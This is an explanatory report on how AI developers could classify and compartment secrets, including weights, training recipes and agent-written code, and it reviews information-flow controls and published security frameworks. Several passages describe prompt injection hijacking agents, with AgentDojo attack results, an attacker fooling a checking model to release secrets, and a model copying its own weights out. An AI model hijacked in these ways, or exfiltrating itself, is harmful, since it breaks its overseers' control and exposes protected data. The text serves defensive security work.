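Formal classification begins at level 3. The developer labels its insights and documents with grades such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", according to the competitive harm and security risk of disclosure. The label determines which compartment the material belongs in, who can approve access and what extra protection it needs. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of approved people and its own confidentiality agreement. Monitoring software raises an alert if someone collects material from several compartments at once.

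Compartments limit how much one theft can reveal. At level 1, an attacker with any employee's password can read every team's work. At level 4, an attacker who controls all the data team's servers can't decrypt the training team's files. At level 5, nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments, so a spy has to recruit a different person in each.

In this example, Dr Chen never receives the recipe, but she needs to know how its performance changes with the data, and a skilled researcher might infer part of the recipe from that. A secret that fits in one sentence is much harder to keep out of a summary than one that takes thousands of lines of code.

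### What the experts disputed

The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels, the need for compartments, and the danger from insiders and spies. They disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio emissions. Some with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that it was necessary or worth the cost, while most from intelligence agencies considered it essential against hostile states.

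The most controversial measures would slow research or change a company's culture. Level 5, for example, may require staff to live on site. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption.

A rough calculation shows why this is hard to settle. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the same computing power becomes about three times as effective each year. If strict compartments slow Northmoor's research by a fifth, its yearly gain falls from 3 times to about 2.4 times, and this loss recurs every year. If a rival steals six months of Northmoor's insights, the rival's computing power becomes about 1.7 times as effective, which is a one-time gain. With these numbers, strict compartments are worthwhile for the company if they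 prevent a likely theft, but not if theft was unlikely or the compartments wouldn't stop it. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone else.

### Is a short list of crown jewels enough?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protecting a few crown jewels may not be enough, because important insights can be small, many people need them, and each may exist in several places at once. Securing only the model weights and one code repository would leave those insights exposed in chat messages, on laptops and in conversation.

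The warning applies more to short lists of assets than to MITRE's crown jewels analysis, which can include people and messaging systems if the participants think of them. But Northmoor's map included none of its research insights, because nobody had listed keeping research secret as part of a mission.

The main objection to the warning is that a stolen idea is no use by itself. Someone who steals weights can run the model at once, given enough chips, while someone who steals a training recipe also needs data, skilled staff and usually far more computing power. Suppose Northmoor has 100,000 chips, and what it learned in a year lets each chip do three times as much. If a rival with 30,000 chips stole all of those insights and could use them, its chips would do the work of 90,000, and Northmoor's lead would shrink from tenfold to just over threefold. A group with 1,000 chips would get the equivalent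 of 3,000, which still isn't enough to compete.

Rediscovery reduces the value further, because a rival that would have worked out the same techniques within four months saves at most four months by stealing them. RAND's best-known examples, including the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback, are ideas that their inventors published. They show how valuable an idea can be, but they aren't cases of a thief catching up by stealing one.

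The objection is weaker for techniques that improve a finished model. Fine-tuning methods and software that helps a model use tools can take little computing power to apply, so a small team could use them on a publicly available model without training one. A thief without enough chips could also sell a training recipe to someone who has them. If the insights include records of failed experiments, which the buyer could not learn from a finished model, the buyer can avoid repeating those failures.

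The warning therefore applies most strongly to well-equipped rivals and to cheap techniques that could make public models more dangerous. It applies less to large engineering systems, which are harder to copy and use. Northmoor could still keep a short list of insights for its strictest compartments, choosing those that are compact and transferable and that others are unlikely to find soon. It would have to protect many more places and people than insights, because a single insight might be in a code repository, a slide deck and the heads of 40 engineers.

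## Can labels keep up with assets that training keeps regenerating?

Northmoor could draw up its short list of insights once and revise it a few times a year. Its models and data change much faster, because every training run produces thousands of new files based on old ones. A derived artefact is anything made from a protected model or dataset, such as a compressed copy of the weights or a log of the run. Each derived artefact needs a label.

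### What one run leaves behind

Suppose Northmoor trains its successor model for 56 days and saves a checkpoint every day. Engineers then fine-tune the finished model (train it further for particular jobs) and quantise it to run on cheaper machines. They also make three distilled models by downloading small public models and training them on the new model's answers. The new model writes synthetic data (artificial text for training later models), testers write evaluation reports, and the computers record logs. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as file search, write most of the code.

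The table gives illustrative numbers. The third column shows how many of each a careful reviewer would put at Northmoor's top level, "highly restricted".

| Artefact | Number | Deserve the top label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily checkpoints | 56 | 36 | The first 20 are no better than public models |
| Fine-tuned versions | 12 | 12 | They keep the new model's abilities |
| Compressed copies | 4 | 4 | They keep nearly all of its abilities |
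| Distilled models | 3 | 1 | Only the largest comes close to the new model |
| Synthetic datasets | 20 | 5 | Five contain worked reasoning that a rival could train on |
| Evaluation reports | 200 | 10 | Ten describe ways past the safeguards |
| Log files | 500 | 50 | Fifty record the settings of the training recipe |
| Agents' code changes | 5,000 | 100 | A hundred contain part of the recipe |
| Total | 5,795 | 218 | |

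Only about 4% of the files deserve the top label, but someone has to find them.

Real developers probably have a harder job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. By September the share was above 90%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which covers the company's filing for a stock market listing. Over the three months to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic points out that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, but badly written code can also contain secrets.

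About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company screened more than a billion of their actions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models write) in June 2026 as in November 2025.

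People can't read all this, let alone label it. Anthropic estimated that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). If one in 100 of the billion actions in August had produced something worth labelling, labelling at ten seconds each would have occupied more than 170 full-time staff that month. Ten seconds is also too short to recognise a training recipe, so software has to label most files by rule.

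### Four rules for the same files

Northmoor could choose among four rules:

- Inheritance: a file takes the label of the file it started from. This is close to the derivative classification that governments use.
- Highest input: a file takes the highest label of anything that went into it.
- Secret from creation: every file starts at the top level and stays there until someone lowers it, as with American nuclear weapons data.
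- Measured capability: testers measure what a model can do, and the model gets the top label if it passes a threshold. The SL5 draft's covered models work in this way.

To compare them, suppose the recipe, the training run and the new model all carry the top label. Most of Northmoor's code is "internal", but 300 of the agents' changes go into the store that holds the recipe. Agents wrote half of the 5,000 changes in sessions where they had also read a top-level document.

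| Rule | Files at the top level | Overprotected | Underprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | 1,092 | 895 | 21 |
| Highest input | 3,295 | 3,077 | 0 |
| Secret from creation | 5,795 | 5,577 | 0 |
| Measured capability | 53 | 0 | 165 |

Label inheritance puts almost everything from the run at the top level, including 190 evaluation reports that contain nothing more sensitive than arithmetic or French scores. It misses the largest distilled model, which started as a public file but was trained using a secret one. It also misses 20 code changes where an agent had read the recipe and wrote part of it into an ordinary program.

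The highest-input rule catches all 21 of these, because it counts the new model's answers and everything the agent read. But it also puts 2,500 code changes at the top level, most of which have nothing to do with the recipe. If Northmoor treated everything as secret from creation, even an engineer who asked an agent to correct a spelling mistake on the company website would need top-level access to see the result. Northmoor would then have to give that access to nearly everyone, and each of them could leak the 218 files that matter.

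Taken literally, these three rules also cover the answers Northmoor sells, because the secret weights produce them. At 1,000 answers a second, the company would create more than 86 million top-level documents a day and send them all to customers. Any workable scheme therefore needs an approved way to lower labels.

The capability rule avoids this problem and labels every model correctly, if the tests are perfect. But a log or a page of code has no capability to measure, so the rule leaves all the recipe's settings, the reasoning data and the reports on the safeguards unprotected.

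Northmoor would do better to use different rules for different files. It could label weights by capability. For logs and reports, it could write a guide like the Navy's for its buoys. Northmoor's guide would put recipe settings at the top level and machine temperatures at "internal". Agents' code and synthetic text are harder to label because either can contain almost anything.

### Models that nobody has tested

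The capability rule can't determine a new model's label until the model has been tested. Suppose Northmoor saves a checkpoint every day, tests one every 14 days, and needs three days for each round of tests. The new model becomes more capable than public models on day 21. Northmoor judges the day 14 checkpoint harmless, and it doesn't get the result for the day 28 checkpoint until day 31. The ten checkpoints from days 21 to 30 therefore have too low a label, some of them for more than a week. A thief who stole one in that time would have a dangerous model that Northmoor had labeled ordinary.

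The obvious remedy is to give every new set of weights the top label until tests justify a lower one. This disrupts work less for weights than for code, because few staff need to open the file. If testing is delayed, the file is overprotected instead of exposed.

However, tests find only the capabilities that testers can bring out. With better fine-tuning or tools, a distilled model that falls below the threshold in March might exceed it in June, although its file has not changed. Northmoor would need to set the labelling threshold somewhat below the level that worries it, and retest models when new techniques appear.

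### Label creep

Information-flow control is software that attaches labels to data, passes the labels on as programs use the data, and blocks transfers that the labels forbid. The Bell-LaPadula rules are an early example. The best-known weakness of information-flow control is label creep. Labels rise whenever secret and ordinary data mix, so more and more of the system's data ends up with the highest label unless something lowers the labels again.

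Northmoor's 2,500 code changes show how quickly this can happen. If agents read documents at random, the chance that a session reaches the top level is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of documents at the top level)^(documents read)

If 1% of documents are at the top level and an agent reads 70 at random in a session, it has about a 50% chance of reading at least one top-level document. If it does, the highest-input rule gives the top label to everything it writes in that session. Other agents then read what it wrote, so the label spreads. Once 5% of documents are at the top level, the chance is 97%. Real agents don't read at random, and access rules keep many of them away from the recipe, so the label would spread more slowly, but nothing in the rule would reverse the spread.

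*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) lists the remedies that older systems use. Engineers can trace more precisely which inputs affected which outputs, split the work into smaller compartments, or build a controlled way to lower labels, which computer scientists also call declassification.

Engineers can trace which inputs affect an ordinary program's output. They can inspect a payroll program, for example, and see that the total doesn't depend on employees' addresses. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), the only safe assumption currently is that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. The paper calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

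Some researchers are trying to measure the flow of information instead. *GIF* (2026) describes software that estimates how strongly each labelled fragment of the input affects the text a model writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each source. But as *GIF* acknowledges, a strong influence isn't necessarily harmful, because answering a user's request may require private information. Measuring amounts also works poorly for algorithmic insights, since some of them fit in one sentence.

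### Passing labels through AI agents

Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested another approach at Microsoft in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system, FIDES, keeps the agent from seeing data with a stricter label. When a tool returns such data, FIDES stores it in a variable, which the agent can pass on by name without reading the contents. At Northmoor, an agent could send the recipe to a cleared researcher this way and then go back to ordinary code, because the recipe never entered its working text.

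When the agent needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a separate model that has no tools and restrict the reply to a fixed form such as yes or no. A policy might give a yes-or-no reply a lower label than the contents, since it carries only one bit of information. The policy would also have to limit the number of questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility among a million.

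Costa and colleagues ran their tests on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks. The attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page to hijack an agent that reads it. The labels marked data as trusted or untrusted, and software blocked actions that the labels didn't allow. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model without these checks, and none succeeded against any of the agents that had them.

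The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The ordinary agent's losses come from label creep. One untrusted email lowers the trust level of everything the agent does afterwards, so the software blocks its next payment or message. FIDES recovered part of the loss in three settings. It did worse in travel because hiding data brought no benefit when the policies already allowed most of the tools, and because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average advantage over the ordinary agent with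 checks rose from 8% to 16%. Models have improved a good deal since o1, so these figures probably understate what such a system could do now.

The experiment is weaker evidence about secrecy. Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data, although labels for confidential data combine in the same way. They also marked data as untrusted wherever the benchmark placed an attack, so their labels were correct from the start, whereas Northmoor would have to find its secrets before it could label them.

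FIDES also tracks only what an agent sends, not what an observer could infer from its decisions. If an agent emails a colleague only when a secret experiment succeeds, the email's arrival reveals the result. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking such leaks would prevent most useful actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the guarantee is weakest where data and instructions are interchangeable, as they normally are for a language model.

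Siddiqui and colleagues, whose work Costa and colleagues describe, lower labels in a different way. Their software finds the messages that influenced a model's response and has the model write the response again using only those messages. The new response is of comparable quality, and it can carry a lower label if the discarded messages were the secret ones.

A developer can also arrange its agents so that fewer of them are exposed to secrets. Gregory and colleagues simulated this without a language model. They generated tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file) and divided the calls among agents in various layouts. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, which spread to every agent that received the information. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced the label or were made by an agent that already had it.

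Layouts in which agents could contact each other directly did best. In a star layout, a central agent relays every message and soon collects every label. With four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, the star put about five percentage points more calls under the sensitive label than the best possible layout did. Adding agents helped, and so did giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents, as Northmoor would do by letting only certain agents open the recipe. But direct contact gives the security team more links to watch. Five agents that can all reach each other have 10 links, and 20 have 190.

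Even the best layout left many calls under the sensitive label, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that developers also need a way to lower labels. The simulation is pessimistic in one respect, because its agents never forget anything and labels never fall. It also counts calls under a high label rather than failed tasks. The results therefore support the ranking of layouts better than any estimate of how much work Northmoor would lose.

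### Assistants that cross compartments

An assistant that can read every team's files may reveal one team's secrets to another, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned. Labels that list a document's permitted readers make it clear when the assistant may answer. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read the recipe, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read the data plan, an answer that draws on both may go only to Ben and Carl. An answer that draws on six teams' files may have no permitted reader.

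The simplest safeguard is for the assistant to search only the files that the person asking can already open. This protects files only as well as the permissions do, and those may be as loose as Linwei Ding's lawyers said Google's were. Loose permissions may do little harm while staff don't know where to look, but an assistant that searches everything they can open will find the files for them. It can also combine harmless details into something sensitive, like the list of buoy deliveries in the Navy's guide.

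A second check can inspect each message before it leaves. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FLOWSEAL, which compares the label on an agent's message with its recipient. FLOWSEAL can take its labels from the existing lists that control who may open which file. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model reads the message and returns only "safe" or "blocked", because giving a reason could reveal the secret.

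Neither safeguard is enough when the secrets are in the assistant's weights, yet companies have good reason to build such assistants. HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*, a Japanese summary of a Google paper, reports that Google trained a model on about a trillion tokens of internal code, code reviews, documents and logs. In a blind trial with 29,000 Google developers, those using this model needed 23.1% fewer exchanges to finish a task than those using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

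There seems to be no public case of an assistant like this revealing one team's secrets to another. But a model uses the same weights for everyone, so it can't keep one compartment's material from people outside it as reliably as a file store can. Under the highest-input rule, the assistant would carry every compartment's label, and only people with access to every compartment could use it. FIDES wouldn't detect such a leak, because Costa and colleagues assume the model itself is public and track only what it reads during a task.

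Northmoor could train its assistant only on material that all staff may see, and let it look up restricted files with each user's own permissions. Northmoor would lose some of the benefit of training, since the most useful lessons may be in the restricted files. It could instead fine-tune a separate assistant for each compartment, but each one would be another set of weights to protect.

### When AI secrets expire

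The usual limits of ten or 25 years on American government secrets are far too long for most AI secrets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated the gap between the best closed models and the best ones anyone can download at about a year in 2024 and about three months in late 2025. These are averages, and later releases may have changed the gap, but a ten-year label would last many times longer than it.

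Faster progress also means that a given lead in capabilities lasts less time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the organisation's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two before. A ten-point lead therefore amounts to only about half as many months as it did before.

Training also gets cheaper. At the eight-month halving rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a rival could match Northmoor's $5.6 million model for about $700,000 after two years. After ten years at that rate, the cost would be about $170. The trend is unlikely to hold for that long, but the weights would have lost most of their value well before then.

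A fixed declassification date works poorly because artefacts lose their sensitivity for different reasons. American officials can tie declassification to an event instead, and Northmoor could do the same.

| Artefact | Event that ends the need for the top label |
|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | A public model matches their dangerous abilities |
| Training recipe | Someone publishes it, or a better method replaces it |
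| Report on ways past the safeguards | Northmoor retires every model with the same weakness |
| Logs of customers' conversations | None, while disclosure could still harm the customers |

For weights, the comparison with public models has to cover particular abilities. A public model might match Northmoor's on general tests but be much worse at breaking into computer networks. Releasing Northmoor's weights would then do harm that the average score didn't reflect. Caution also makes sense because Northmoor can lower a label later but can't recall a file that outsiders have copied.

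A downgrading rule has to specify more than the event. *Agent libOS* (2026) uses a scheme from earlier research that sorts such rules by what they release, who may release it, where and when. In the paper's own system, each permission covers one exact message from one sender to one recipient, and can be used only once. If an agent changes a word after approval, it needs a new permission. For Northmoor, "the safety team may publish evaluation results" would be too vague for software to enforce, but "the head of testing may release version 3 of this report to outside auditors after the model's launch" would be specific enough.

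It's less clear whether to let a model approve a release. FLOWSEAL lets a model approve one when the recipient is unknown. *Agent libOS* lets a model block a release or refer it to someone else, but not approve it. The stricter approach is safer, because an attacker who learns to fool the checking model could get any secret out. But it leaves more decisions for people, who already can't read everything that agents write. Northmoor could let software approve yes-or-no answers within a fixed limit and files that match a written guide, and still require human approval for weights and for free text from top-level sessions.

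Lowering one file's label doesn't lower the labels of the files made from it. When Northmoor publishes its training recipe, the 50 logs that record the recipe's settings stay at the top level, as the detection distance did in the analyst's paper on buoys. If Northmoor records each file's inputs as well as its label, software can recalculate the labels whenever an input changes.

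## What have AI developers and standards bodies adopted?

Real developers decide mostly in private how to label files like Northmoor's. Their published policies deal mainly with model weights. The most detailed public document on protecting weights, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, isn't binding on anyone yet. The European Union, California, NIST and an industry body have also issued rules or advice.

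### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, published the draft in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5, RAND's top security level, by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to do so within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips with the right security features. A company that followed only the draft would still lack most of the ordinary controls that SL5 needs.

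The standard is an overlay on NIST's *SP 800-53*, the catalogue of security controls from which federal agencies choose after rating their systems. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds guidance for a particular use. Many of NIST's controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. One requires two people to approve certain commands but lets the organisation decide which commands. For this blank, Thiergart and colleagues suggest operations on covered models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them, and they require one of the two people to be a custodian of the weights. They chose an overlay because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and can see exactly what SL5 adds.

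Each developer sets its own threshold for covered models, so two companies could treat equally dangerous models differently. The draft has no document levels equivalent to Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. It treats information as SL5-protected or not, and makes finer distinctions by location.

All SL5 work happens on a network with no connection to the outside world. Covered models sit in Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines within that network. Researchers can run untested code in confined environments elsewhere on the network, but only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody can write code interactively there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limit may rule out training one model across several sites, and they haven't yet decided how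 high to set it.

Protecting a whole network avoids much of the labelling problem. If Northmoor's training run took place on such a network, all 5,795 of its files would be protected from the start, and nobody would have to find the 218 that matter. But some files have to leave, such as a research paper or a product update, and then somebody has to assess what they contain. Thiergart and colleagues' additions to NIST's control on information flow deal with data coming in. Under them, staff hold outside data in a separate area, software screens it for poisoned or malicious content, and people review what the software flags. The additions don't cover how a file made inside the network could be given a lower grade and released.

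### Do the five sensitivity levels grade assets, jobs or people?

The standard also has five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which are easy to confuse with RAND's SL1 to SL5. The task force set them out in a separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, in November 2025. The levels grade access to assets, and descriptions differ on whether a level applies to a job or a person.

In the March draft, a company assigns a level to every position according to its access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure. Ordinary corporate jobs are SenL-1 and weight custodians are SenL-5. The draft also refers to a "SenL-5 clearance", which a person holds rather than a position. *Personnel Screening*, a later web version of one of the SL5 Task Force's controls, describes the levels as classifying personnel by the sensitivity of their access.

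The descriptions usually lead to the same result, because the company grades the job and then vets whoever fills it. They differ when someone's access doesn't match their job. Suppose a Northmoor engineer moves from the weights team to the website team, but nobody removes her old login. Her new job is SenL-1, but her access is still SenL-5. A company that looks only at job titles would stop monitoring her closely. Grading her access is safer because it would keep her at the top level until someone deleted the login.

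Neither version grades files. To use the levels, a company first has to make its own list of sensitive assets and work out which jobs give access to them.

| Level | What staff agree to | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement, monitoring | Background form and basic checks, then periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | Deeper checks and closer monitoring |
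| SenL-4 | Also two-person approval and notice of travel | Also interviews with the person and their referees |
| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving | Also intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

One rule in the March draft could make the top level very large. Only people with SenL-5 may enter Red Zones, which are hardened areas, without an escort. The whole network is inside Red Zones, including the places where researchers log in. If Northmoor had 20 weight custodians and 600 researchers, it would have to vet all 620 at the top level or have the custodians escort everyone else all day. The later screening text refers to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, which would cover far fewer people.

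### What the levels borrow from government

The idea of grading jobs by sensitivity comes from the US civil service. eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* requires the head of each agency to designate the positions that could affect national security, and sorts them into noncritical-sensitive, critical-sensitive and special-sensitive. Under NIST's catalogue, organisations should judge how much damage a person could do by misconduct in the job, and investigate candidates accordingly.

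Thiergart and colleagues also borrow the SF-86, a long questionnaire that asks applicants for a US security clearance about such things as their relatives, travel and debts. Under the draft, staff at every level complete a "Private SF-86", which the company checks against sources that private firms may lawfully use. The foreign contact reports, the compartments and the rule that two people must be present also come from government practice.

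A company can't copy the investigation that goes with the form. It has no right to search police or intelligence files, so it wouldn't know if a security service already suspected an applicant's business partner of working for a foreign state. Privacy law also restricts how closely it can watch its own staff. Thiergart and colleagues single out California and Illinois as places where this may be hard, and they haven't settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. They describe their levels as the closest the private sector can get to government clearances, and doubt they would be enough against a top-priority operation by a capable state.

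The task force's later text therefore offers two routes. In a formal partnership, government investigators would do the vetting, which gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. Otherwise, companies would use the sensitivity levels on their own. Nevo's 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also said that employment law might need to change, and cited the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent.

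According to Just Security, a law and policy site, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting personnel. No developer seems to have announced that government investigators vet its staff.

No developer appears to have announced that it meets the SL5 draft either. Thiergart and colleagues thank security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but say that contributors don't necessarily endorse the document. A biography published by MATS, a research training programme, says that the SL5 team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. These accounts come from people involved in the project, and building a prototype shows interest in the standard more than adoption.

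### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on severe risks that links security to what a model can do. Northmoor considered this measured capability rule for its weights.

Anthropic has revised its policy most often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The company grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels. At level 3, it aimed to protect model weights from most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. This aim did not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, or insiders with standing access to the systems that process weights.

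Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape laws, but it said only some of this had happened. The company also added outside review of its regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for security and other safeguards.

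The new version also widened the list of attackers. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic kept its level 3 measures and that its security must now cover insider threats. Anthropic recommended that the whole industry protect against insiders, including chief executives, and named RAND's SL4. The company separates what it commits to do alone from what it recommends for every developer, and thezvi found it unclear how far it would try to meet the higher standard if others didn't.

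He concluded that the document was a plan and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. That is a fair description of the commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped, but regular public reports may still be more informative than a promise that outsiders can't verify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. It keeps the industry recommendations, the roadmap and the Risk Reports, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

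Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the company's changes to the policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for models that automate AI research and models that help develop new biological or chemical weapons. Changing a threshold can alter which models get the strongest protection even if the models stay the same. The report also includes model weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by Anthropic's own models inside the company. The SL5 draft likewise treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, although its first version has no measures specifically for that case.

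On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause may limit misuse by customers, but it doesn't make the weights less worth stealing. They still exist as files, and a thief may want them more than the weights of a model that anybody can pay to use.

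### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It no longer tracks persuasion. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic adopted a similar clause in February 2026.

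Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, complained that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. This is slightly harsh, since an appendix to OpenAI's framework lists the kinds of controls the company expects, such as access management and independent audits. But he was right that a reader can't tell which attackers those controls should stop.

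The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and matches each to one of RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. This version also added a threshold for models that could manipulate people harmfully.

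RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should stop, so readers can work out which attackers it would not stop. Nevo pointed out that SL2 would stop opportunistic professionals but not criminal syndicates or insiders. By this measure, Google DeepMind's planned security for a model that could help kill thousands of people would not protect against an employee like Linwei Ding. The company argues that strict security at one developer achieves much less if others don't follow. That may be true of a capability that several rivals already have, but it is a weak reason for a company that is ahead to accept looser security.

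The three policies give a rule for the model but contain very little about grading research notes, code or logs. The companies may still grade these materials, since the Ding trial showed that Google rates its documents internally, but outsiders can't see the rules.

### What outside rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Each signatory sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders as well as outsiders without state backing. Signatories judge for themselves which other attackers to expect, so the Code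 doesn't automatically require protection against foreign intelligence agencies.

The Code's advice on unreleased weights is more specific. Signatories should keep a secure register of every device and location that holds them, encrypt them, and watch for copying to devices the company doesn't manage. With such a register, Northmoor would have known about the researcher's laptop without a crown jewels analysis, but only if the researcher had reported the copy or the monitoring had caught it.

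The Code also exempts a model from protection if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Otherwise, protection lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Northmoor could use almost the same test to lower the labels on old checkpoints. But the Code compares overall capability, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at one dangerous task.

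California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Weights count as unreleased if the company hasn't published them, even if customers can use the model online.

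SB 53 doesn't say how good a company's security has to be. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A company must report a theft of weights if it results in death or injury, so it wouldn't necessarily have to report a quiet theft by an intelligence agency. The law also requires companies to report some other serious incidents.

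METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a policy for an imaginary AI developer, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, doesn't believe the policy would reduce risks to acceptable levels. It also warns that the policy may not fully comply with the rules, so the example gives reason to doubt that compliance is enough but doesn't prove that it isn't.

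### Voluntary advice

NIST is writing its own overlays on *SP 800-53* for AI. In October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. NIST plans overlays for five uses, such as running AI agents, and one is for developers. It intends to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of components such as model weights, training and test data, and configuration settings, which is a broader list than most.

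NIST's work on the overlays has gone slowly. It hoped to publish the first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, its project page had a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, not AI developers. Once the overlays are published, organisations can use as much or as little of them as they like.

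The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices has one line of advice on classification, in a list of measures against insiders: "Label sensitive information and data accordingly." The brief doesn't suggest how many levels to use, who should assign them or what each should require.

The Forum gives more detailed advice on access than on labelling. It recommends that firms give people and programs only the access their work needs, require two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks, and encrypt weights in databases, file systems and backups. It also recommends backups robust enough to restore a model after loss or tampering, but doesn't discuss the risk that each extra copy adds. The Forum calls the brief a starting point, and the advice is sensible, but a firm could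 follow the labelling recommendation by using a single label, "sensitive".

### The schemes compared

| Source | Assets named | Grading rule | Trigger for stronger protection | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Covered models, research and software, inputs, outputs | Protected or not, with five levels for access | Threshold set by the developer | None yet, as the company certifies its own sites |
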